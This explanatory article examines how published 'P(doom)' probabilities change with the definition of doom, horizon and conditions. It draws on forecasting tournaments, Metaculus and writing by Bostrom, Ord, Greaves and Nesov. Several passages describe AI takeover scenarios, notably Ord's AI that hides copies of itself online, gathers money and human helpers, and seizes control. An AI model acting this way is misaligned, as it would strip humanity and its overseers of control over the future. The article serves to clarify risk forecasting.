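# How published AI doom probabilities count partial and survivable loss-of-control outcomes

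## What a probability of doom can refer to

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring disaster on humanity as a whole. "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people count only human extinction. Others include the death of most people, permanent rule by AI systems over the survivors, or the loss of most of what humanity could have become. Press reports and podcasts often quote a single headline probability for a person without saying which of these outcomes it covers.

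The earliest known use of "p(doom)" covered doom from any cause. It appears in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently and suspected that frightening forecasts are a good way to get attention. His examples included the Doomsday Clock, a symbol mainly of nuclear danger, and the astronomer Martin Rees's figure of one in two in the book *Our Final Century*.

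For more than a decade, only a small circle of people used the term P(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes it as an inside joke that quickly became prominent in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that spring, and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to issue public warnings. The term drew renewed attention in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, posted on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. By October, the economist Harford (2026) had called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

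Coverage of Hubinger's post shows how loosely people use the term p(doom). The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined it as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defined it more broadly, as the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and noted that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Within about a week, three writers presented the 10–25% figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in different ways. Scribner presented it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, took it for the probability of "something bad happening". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, quoted it straight after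 explaining p(doom) as the odds that a runaway AI system exterminates all of humankind.

### The outcomes behind the word

Six terms cover most of what people have in mind.

*Extinction* means that no humans are left, though some forecasting questions also count a world with fewer than 5,000 survivors. A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity. In most forecasting questions, that share is more than 10% within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population.

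Three terms concern power, regardless of how many people die. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes in ways people cannot stop at the time. It may affect only some systems or places, and people may later reverse it. In an *AI takeover*, misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, come to hold effectively all power. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive but can never again decide the course of their civilization.

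An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A war that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. People disagree about how large a loss of potential must be to count as drastic.

"Existential risk" sounds like "risk to our existence", and many people use it that way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) avoided this ambiguity by stating at the start that "x-risk" would refer only to extinction by AI. Gowers then estimated that lowering this risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation depends on the outcome killing everyone, and the same reduction in the risk of a takeover that leaves people alive would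 save hardly any lives.

When nobody defines doom, two people can give different probabilities even though they expect similar outcomes. The best-known complaint about this is a LessWrong post by the writer Isaac King. In a comment on it, Vladimir Nesov imagined a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think humans will very probably lose power to AI and don't worry much that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and says 90%. Bob takes doom to mean extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely. Bob puts it at 95% but accepts it for the sake of progress, so they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether progress justifies disempowerment. In another comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said it was usually better to name the concrete outcome, such as human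 extinction or AI takeover, than to rely on the term "existential risk".

### What a forecaster has to fix

Besides naming the outcome, anyone who publishes a probability of doom has to specify the cause, the horizon (the date or period within which the outcome must occur) and any condition on which the estimate depends.

A probability of doom can cover different causes. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, some people count only disasters caused by misaligned AI, while others count every existential risk that powerful AI creates, including deliberate misuse by humans. Only the wider count would include an attack by terrorists who designed a virus with an AI system's help. Some people also include disasters in which AI plays no part. When a reader asked about this, King (2024) agreed in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that one person might report a high figure because they fear bioterrorism,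 and someone else might think they fear AI.

Harford illustrates the size of the effect with forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The project has AI systems forecast disasters of several sizes, up to the loss of 10% of the world's population. The systems give a less than 5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050, and an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by the same year.

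The same project's forecast for AI drops from under 5% to under 0.5% when the horizon is 2030 instead of 2050. People who give figures in conversation seldom mention a date. King lists interpretations ranging from "within 5-10 years" to "within 80-200 years", and believes that the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future.

Horizons also slip when others repeat a figure. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk retold this as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The difference is large. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030:

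1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.04

Here 0.9 is the chance of getting through the whole decade, and 4.3 is the number of years from September 2026 to the end of 2030. If the risk rises as AI systems grow more capable, an even smaller share of it falls before 2031.

The condition is the easiest of the four to overlook. Some people estimate the chance of doom on the assumption that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Others give an overall chance, which also allows for the possibility that nobody builds such a system before the horizon. If doom requires AGI, the two figures are related as follows:

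P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI)

The vertical bar means "given". A person who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and that doom would follow in 40% of those cases, can report either 40% (given AGI) or 20% (overall). King points out that different arguments also apply to each figure. A critic can object to an overall estimate for the next ten years on the grounds that language models will never amount to AGI. That objection doesn't apply to an estimate that assumes AGI, where the main issue becomes how difficult such a system would be to align.

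In a thread reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a useful probability of doom must also depend on what people do about the danger. He would rather ask which minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone unless governments step in, but is confident that they will, may honestly report a low probability. A listener could easily take that figure as a reason for governments to do nothing.

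Hubinger's post specifies the outcome (the death of all humans), the cause (AI) and the horizon (ten years). It omits only the condition, since it does not state whether the 10% already allows for everything people will do to prevent the outcome.

### One forecaster, five headlines

The example below uses an imaginary forecaster to show how a probability of doom depends on which outcome it refers to. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

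The forecaster holds the cause, the horizon and the condition constant and varies only the outcome. The cause is AI systems acting against human wishes, so a war or an epidemic that people start with AI's help does not count. The horizon is the year 2100. The probabilities are unconditional, so they already allow for the chance that nobody builds dangerous systems and for whatever people do to prevent harm. The forecaster divides the future into six outcomes, exactly one of which will happen.

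| Outcome by 2100 | Share of people killed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI systems take over and kill everyone | 100% | 5% |
| B. AI systems take over permanently, with mass death | 70% | 4% |
| C. AI systems take over permanently and confine humans to the solar system | almost none | 9% |
| D. Humans lose control and regain it, with mass death | 20% | 4% |
| E. Humans lose control and regain it, with few deaths | very few | 8% |
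| F. None of these | none from this cause | 70% |

The outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the forecaster can add their probabilities to get any group's probability. If a journalist asks for the forecaster's P(doom), the forecaster could honestly give at least five different answers.

| What "doom" means | Outcomes counted | Headline probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A | 5% |
| Most people die | A + B | 9% |
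| More than a tenth of people die | A + B + D | 13% |
| AI takeover | A + B + C | 18% |
| Any loss of control | A + B + C + D + E | 30% |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same throughout. If a newspaper printed 5% one year and 30% the next, the forecaster would seem to have changed their mind dramatically. Using the term "existential catastrophe" would give a sixth headline figure, either 9% or 18%, depending on whether being confined to the solar system in outcome C counts as a drastic enough loss of potential.

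The same beliefs also yield conditional probabilities. Given a takeover, the forecaster's probability of extinction is 5 ÷ 18, or about 28%. Given any loss of control, it is 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. A reader who misses the words "given a takeover" will think the forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 28% instead of 5%, which is more than five times too high.

Forecasters can also give the same number while disagreeing about what would happen. Suppose a second forecaster thinks any takeover would kill everyone, and so gives outcome A 18% and outcomes B and C 0%. Asked about takeover, both forecasters say 18%. But the second thinks extinction is more than three times as likely as the first does, and would presumably be much less interested in plans for how people might live under AI rule.

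Many published figures lie between 5% and 30%, and the imaginary forecaster could give any figure in that range by changing the definition of doom, without changing any beliefs. Two people's figures within it may therefore differ only because they define the term differently. Some users of the term are untroubled by this. They say that a 50% chance of doom is alarming whichever outcome it covers, and that casual conversation seldom has room for definitions. They have a point when figures are far apart, since a person who says 90% and a person who says 0.1% almost certainly disagree about AI, and the definition is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

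The first three headlines depend on how many people die and the last two on who holds power, so the five also do not form a single scale from mild to severe. Outcome D, in which 20% of people die and the rest recover control, counts as doom under the ten-percent threshold but not under the takeover definition. The reverse is true of outcome C, in which almost everybody lives but humans never govern themselves again.

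## Counting the dead, from global catastrophe to extinction

A definition of doom based on deaths has to state how many people must die and how quickly. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on short-range political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations.

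Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Participants estimated the chance of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table shows the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, and covers only disasters that AI causes. Each ratio is the catastrophe figure divided by the extinction figure.

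| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters: ratio | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts: ratio | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Anything that reduced humanity to 5,000 people by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe. If no more than 10% of people died in any five years, at least 1.5 billion would still be alive at the end of the 78 years from 2022 to 2100:

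8 billion × 0.9^(78/5) ≈ 1.5 billion

The catastrophe figure therefore includes the extinction figure, and dividing the second by the first gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. By 2100 that chance is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. It is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Both groups thought that an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would most likely leave far more than 5,000 survivors.

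Superforecasters' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times their probability of extinction, and experts' is 4 times theirs. The experts' probability is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about 8 times for extinction. The choice of threshold therefore matters nearly as much as the disagreement between the two groups. A reader who compared the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, without noticing the different thresholds, would think the groups differed by a factor of 32.

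The superforecasters also estimated the risk from all causes by 2100, at 9.05% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. Quoting these as AI forecasts overstates the superforecasters' AI figures by a factor of more than four for catastrophe and more than two and a half for extinction.

The choice of threshold can change which of two dangers ranks higher. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly double their figure for AI, but they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

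### Why killing everyone looked so much harder

The teams' written reasons explain much of the gap. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of civilization. Another thought an AI system at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Several teams stressed the logistical difficulty of killing eight billion people who would be trying to stay alive.

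These arguments work best if an AI system has to find its victims. Participants with higher forecasts replied that people might die as a side effect. For example, a system whose goal was to stop metal from corroding could strip oxygen from the atmosphere, or a system that ran better in the cold could cool the planet. Living somewhere as remote as the Sahara would not protect people from either. A forecaster's ratio of catastrophe to extinction therefore depends heavily on how they expect AI to kill. The ratio should be high for those who have pandemics and nuclear war in mind and close to one for those who imagine AI remaking the planet. An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists for comparison, has a ratio of exactly one, since it gives 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it killing everyone.

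Counting a few thousand survivors as extinction is only a small exaggeration. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts from several websites, cites a meta-analysis of minimum viable populations (the smallest that can sustain a species in the wild), which found a median of 4,169 individuals across species. Human survivors might manage with fewer if they could still edit their DNA to avoid the effects of inbreeding.

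Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. The fifth who predicted best gave estimates with a much wider gap between the two thresholds. The top superforecasters gave 1.82% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 21. The top AI experts gave 3% and 0.24%, a ratio of 12.5, but there were only five. Hadshar also warns that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot. They may be good at guessing each other's opinions without being better at judging the danger.

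After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters and 23 of the AI experts answered a further survey on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, compared with 0.225% without it. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for AI experts. The survey did not define extinction, so it is unclear whether all the respondents still had the 5,000-survivor threshold in mind.

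The tournament's forecasts all date from October 2022 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The institute also reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that accuracy on these questions did not correlate with participants' views on existential risk. These results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

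### Smaller disasters and the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered catastrophic risk, and its results appear in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

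The definition of catastrophe is close to the tournament's, with the 10% measured against the population when the five years begin. But panelists answered separately for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's forecasts of a catastrophe that AI directly causes:

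| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Every figure in this table is conditional on how fast AI progresses. A person who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the overall chance by 2100 at 6%. The rapid-progress figure of 10% is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. But the two groups contain different people, so the lower figure does not mean that experts have grown less worried.

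The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated what share of each panelist's total risk estimate came from AI. The median share among experts was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The same experts put a catastrophe on the 10% scale by 2050 at between 1% and 5%, depending on the scenario. Some panelists thought that smaller disasters would make large ones less likely, because governments would respond by imposing safeguards.

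California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, sets its threshold for "catastrophic" risk near the bottom of this range. The term covers a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A death toll of a tenth of humanity would be about 16 million times the law's threshold of 50.

None of the questions the institute highlights from the eighth and ninth waves is about disempowerment. The closest is about democracies becoming authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that by 2040 this will have happened to two of the eight largest economies now governed democratically. That outcome would put some humans under the rule of others, but it could happen without AI systems holding any power.

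### What Metaculus users expect

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and submit forecasts, which the site combines into a single figure. Its Ragnarök series covers several kinds of global catastrophe. The basic question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers a fall of that size within any five years, for any reason. In late October 2025 the combined forecast was 35%.

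Two further questions are conditional. In mid-2026, users gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI, according to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. They gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more, as a Metaculus listing from the same period shows. Multiplying the answers gives approximate overall figures:

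P(AI catastrophe) ≈ 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 8.8%

P(AI near-extinction) ≈ 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6%

The ratio is a little over three, lower than either group's in the tournament. Part of the reason is that a 95% fall in population is a much easier threshold to reach than a fall to 5,000 survivors. It would leave about 400 million people alive, more than live in the United States today. Metaculus users gave only a 22% chance that a fall below 400 million, from any cause, would be followed by extinction within 20 years.

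The multiplication is also fragile. A different set of people answered each question, and two catastrophes with different causes could happen before 2100. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* did the same calculation with earlier answers and got 13% for an AI catastrophe, mainly because users then gave AI a 40% share of the risk. Forecasters also disagreed widely on the near-extinction question, with a quarter of them answering 15% or less and another quarter 87.5% or more.

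Forecasts on direct questions about extinction are hard to reconcile. As of autumn 2025, 76 users gave a combined forecast of 2% on *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). At about the same time, some 1,800 users gave a combined forecast of 1% on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers every possible cause. Both forecasts could be right only if populations of under 5,000 often survived to the end of the century.

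*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the person who devised the Ragnarök series, gives more weight to users with good track records. In September 2023 its estimates were 6.16% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3.39% for near-extinction through AI, so more than half of AI catastrophes would have been near-extinctions. For nuclear war the figures were 2.86% and 0.06%, so about one in 48 catastrophes would have been a near-extinction. The tournament's superforecasters had estimated a similar contrast between AI and nuclear weapons, although their figure for extinction through AI was far lower, at 0.38%.

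### Cases that a death count handles badly

None of the forecasts in this section would count an AI takeover that killed no one. The imaginary forecaster's 9% for a takeover that people survive would be left out of the total. One team in the tournament argued for a lower forecast because it expected that any AI systems that meddled in people's lives would probably want "to control and not destroy", since humans might be useful to them. This was reasonable given the question they had to answer, but readers would be wrong to take the resulting low number as reassurance about AI, since some of the people behind it may have expected AI systems to end up in charge.

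Slow disasters can also escape the five-year window. Suppose AI systems gradually took over farmland and energy supplies, and just under 10% of the remaining people died in each five-year period. After 20 years, more than a third of humanity would be gone:

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

That is over 2.7 billion people at today's population, yet the event would never have met the threshold. The institute left climate change out of its tournament questions on catastrophe and extinction partly because experts advised that the effects would come too slowly to kill 10% of people in five years. Metaculus' wording has a further weakness because it measures the fall in population, and in a slow disaster births would offset some of the deaths.

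Causation is the hardest part to judge. If an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for an attack, a general believed it, and a billion people died in the resulting nuclear war, Metaculus users forecasting AI catastrophes would have to decide whether the deaths resulted "principally from the deployment" of AI systems. One could argue that they resulted principally from the missiles or the general's order. The 5,000-survivor question on Metaculus has a looser test. AI counts as the cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely "but for" its substantial involvement during the preceding year. The false alarm would probably meet that test if the war killed enough people.

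Now suppose the general starts the war deliberately and AI-guided drones do most of the killing. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes several questions about smaller disasters that exclude cases in which an AI system follows human orders, and others that include misuse. The same billion deaths could therefore count under one wording but not another. As armies come to rely on AI for everything from logistics to targeting, the "but for" test may become very easy to pass, because no large war could happen without AI. Members of the 2026 panel who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Other members considered the main dangers outside AI substantial in their own right.

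### Why forecasters count deaths anyway

A forecasting question is useful only if people can later agree on the answer, and death tolls are comparatively easy to agree on. National statistics are imperfect, but they wouldn't need to be precise for people to tell whether 800 million had died. Even honest judges would find it much harder to agree on whether humans still governed themselves in a world where AI systems ran most companies and advised every government.

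Death tolls also allow comparisons across dangers. The tournament used the same thresholds for AI and nuclear weapons, so its organizers could see that the ranking of the two risks depended on the threshold. A question about who holds power would have no obvious equivalent for an asteroid.

For a later project, the institute's researchers wanted a broader definition of existential catastrophe that included an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They interviewed experts but could not find satisfactory criteria for either. They settled on extinction or a collapse measurable by population and economic output, which again left out a prosperous world under AI rule.

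Extinction is also awkward to forecast because nobody would be left to reward the people who predicted it. Traders on a prediction market can profit only by betting that humanity survives. To get around this, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a question on the market site Manifold about extinction by 2030. It closes three years early, so traders can profit if the price rises before then. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found it trading at 13%, while a similar question without the early closing date stood at 5%. The incentive may explain part of the difference, though the post also suggests that Yudkowsky's question attracted people who share his views.

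On Metaculus, where users earn points instead of money, one commenter half-jokingly recommended entering the lowest possible probability of extinction by 2100. A reply to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put the chance that a user would still be alive, have an account on a working site and care about the points at about one in 10,000. For a date that distant, even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the temptation to understate the risk. The problem is more serious for questions that resolve within a few years. It is less serious for the 10% threshold than for extinction, since most people would probably survive to collect their points.

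## Existential catastrophe and lost potential

Forecasts that count only deaths leave out a future in which AI systems rule permanently over billions of living people, but the term "existential catastrophe" can include it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The existential catastrophe is the bad outcome itself, though many writers use "existential risk" or "x-risk" for both the risk and the outcome.

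Because the loss has to be permanent, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as an endurable disaster.

Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four groups. He defined three of them in terms of "posthumanity", a stage at which people or their successors have abilities far beyond today's.

| Group | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem |
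| Crunch | Human life continues but never reaches posthumanity | A world government uses surveillance or mind control to halt progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives but achieves very little of what is possible and desirable | A badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues mistaken goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses almost everything people value | Evolution favours colonists who spend all their resources on further colonization |

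Badly programmed superintelligence appears as both a bang and a shriek, since it might or might not kill everyone. Whether an outcome counts as a shriek depends on what one considers desirable. Bostrom gave the example that if a good future has to include most of the people alive today, a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now living would die before it was complete. He did not try to settle whether desirability should depend on present people in this way.

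Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. That figure has no time limit and covers every cause he considered, including asteroids, engineered viruses and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off, so it is not an estimate of doom from AI.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reworded the definition to cover the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the old categories with four new ones based on technological maturity, which is roughly the most advanced technology that physics and economics allow. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. People could live through the other three. In *permanent stagnation*,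 humanity never reaches maturity. In *flawed realization*, it reaches maturity in a way that is very bad and beyond repair. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

### Ord's one in ten

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization continues in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six from all causes and one in ten from unaligned AI, so AI made up about 60% of the total.

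Ord's one-in-ten estimate includes outcomes that people survive. In a passage reprinted in the LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he imagines an AI system that hides copies of itself across the internet, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually takes control of the world. He writes that this "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could easily be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future.

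Some takeovers would not qualify, since Ord allows that people might be lucky and end up with a good or decent future under the new system. The survivable outcomes that do count are deeply flawed or dystopian. Ord's fictional examples are *Brave New World*, where people live shallow lives of engineered contentment, and *With Folded Hands*, where robots protect people so zealously that nobody is free to do anything. Ord also describes people gradually handing over more and more power to AI systems, but presents this as a separate threat from an AI system that seizes control, and it is less clear whether the one in ten estimate includes it.

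Ord's time horizon also differs from the one in a forecasting tournament. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that, when a catastrophe has delayed effects, the point of no return must fall within the hundred years. If AI systems gained irreversible control in 2110, this would count even if nobody died until 2200, but a tournament question about deaths by 2100 or 2150 would not count it.

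Quoting Ord's figure as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone therefore overstates his probability of extinction. The size of the overstatement depends on how much of the 10% he would assign to survivable dystopias, which the figure does not separate from extinction.

### What potential is, and how much must be lost

Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, saying only that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe. Even an event that locked in the present state of civilization would count, if our potential greatly exceeds it. Convergence Analysis proposes a more explicit definition that requires the loss of "the vast majority" of our potential and treats smaller permanent losses as a separate category.

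Potential itself is harder to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines three possible meanings, starting with the value of the best future that is still possible. The problem with this definition is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Suppose a global dictatorship takes over and has a 99% chance of lasting until humans die out. The best future would still be possible because of the remaining 1%, so humanity's potential would not have fallen, even though this is the kind of disaster that the term "existential catastrophe" is meant to cover.

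Potential could instead mean the value we should expect if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. This definition assumes that people will act well, so it leaves out the many existential catastrophes that would happen because they act badly.

Greaves prefers to use expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and summed. An existential catastrophe is then an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. Immediate, painless extinction serves as the zero point. In symbols, an event counts if

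V(before) − V(after) > α × [V(before) − V(extinction)]

where α is the fraction that must be lost. Greaves suggests that 90% would be a reasonable value for α, but that 50% would be too. The concept is vague, so Greaves thinks it right that the number should be vague as well.

How much the choice of α matters depends on which futures are likely. If almost all of them are either close to ideal or close to worthless, setting α at 50% or 90% will give nearly the same probability of catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject this all-or-nothing picture. They argue that people can substantially improve the long-term future without reducing existential risk, for instance by influencing which values and institutions become permanent. A commenter on the forum version of their essay, *Against Maxipok*, replied that most such permanent arrangements would leave the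 future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. The commenter accepted that there are exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that does good things with it and one that does not. That division loses about half the value, so it is a borderline existential catastrophe if α is 50% and falls well short of one if α is 90%.

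Using expected value has an awkward consequence for headline probabilities. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, a future under permanent AI rule is worth 10, and extinction is worth 0. Ann thinks human control and AI rule are equally likely, while Ben gives AI rule 95%. The expected value of the future before anything happens is

Ann: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55

Ben: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5

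If AI rule then arrives, the expected value drops to 10 for both. Ann has lost 45 of 55, or 82%, and Ben has lost 4.5 of 14.5, or 31%. With α at 50%, the same event is an existential catastrophe by Ann's probabilities but not by Ben's. Ben is far more pessimistic, yet he could report a lower probability of existential catastrophe because his expected value was already low. More generally, Greaves notes that an outcome that is already nearly certain takes away little expected value when it happens.

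Greaves also considers dropping "expected" and counting only value that is actually lost. Ann and Ben could then agree on whether AI rule is a catastrophe, but nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that a catastrophe had occurred, since the new rulers might still fall. With expected value, a takeover that seemed 99% likely to last would count as a catastrophe immediately. If people then overthrew the rulers, Greaves would call that an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value as dramatically as a catastrophe lowers it.

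A takeover may also be permanent without anybody outside the ruling group knowing it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to remove, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. The catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, even if people discover only later that it is permanent, so the date of the takeover is the one that matters for a forecast with a deadline.

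### When AI keeps the galaxies

If AI systems took over the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could reach, and left humans the solar system, nobody would have to die. People might be healthy, rich and free to run their own affairs, but they could never expand further or challenge the AI systems around them.

Vladimir Nesov, who imagined the conversation between Alice and Bob, argued in 2025 that this would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even though many people would not call it doom. Humanity's prospects would shrink permanently from billions of galaxies to a single star. Nesov thinks there is a moderate chance that humanity survives in this way, because the AI systems would give up almost nothing by sparing the solar system, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough. Letting humans have the reachable universe would mean giving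 up an enormous amount of resources. Nesov doesn't expect such systems to be cruel, since cruelty would save them no resources.

It follows, Nesov argued, that a 20% probability of doom is compatible with a 90 to 98% probability of existential catastrophe. Elsewhere Nesov made the same point about optimists who put doom at 10 to 20%. A person who gives 20% could divide the future like this:

| Outcome | Does this person call it doom? | Existential catastrophe? | Probability |
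|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or something comparably terrible | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Humans live well but lose nearly all their potential | No | Yes | 70–78% |
| Humanity keeps most of its potential | No | No | 2–10% |

This person would sound fairly optimistic but would expect AI systems to end up with nearly everything. If the probability of doom were 10%, the middle row would rise to between 80% and 88%.

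The table shows only that these beliefs are consistent. Nesov had no survey of how many people who say 20% also expect humanity to lose the galaxies, and some of them may never have considered the question. Nesov's example of an unclear figure came from Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put "x-risk" at between 0 and 10% in an interview. Nesov thought this was unusually low if Mann was using Bostrom's definition. If Mann meant extinction, the figure doesn't show what he expects to happen to humanity if it survives.

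Nesov suspected that the ambiguity sometimes helps people avoid defending what they believe. A low P(doom) is relatively easy to defend when doom means only the worst outcomes, but listeners may assume the speaker also thinks humanity will probably keep its future, which is much harder to defend. Conversely, a speaker who announces a very high P(doom) may be counting many worlds with survivors, and may put extinction at only 50%.

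Nesov suggests stating the probability of permanent disempowerment, or giving separate figures for extinction and existential catastrophe. A single figure can be enough if it is extreme. A 95% probability of extinction leaves at most 5% for all other outcomes, and if the probability of existential catastrophe is 2%, the probability that humanity survives but loses its potential is at most 2%.

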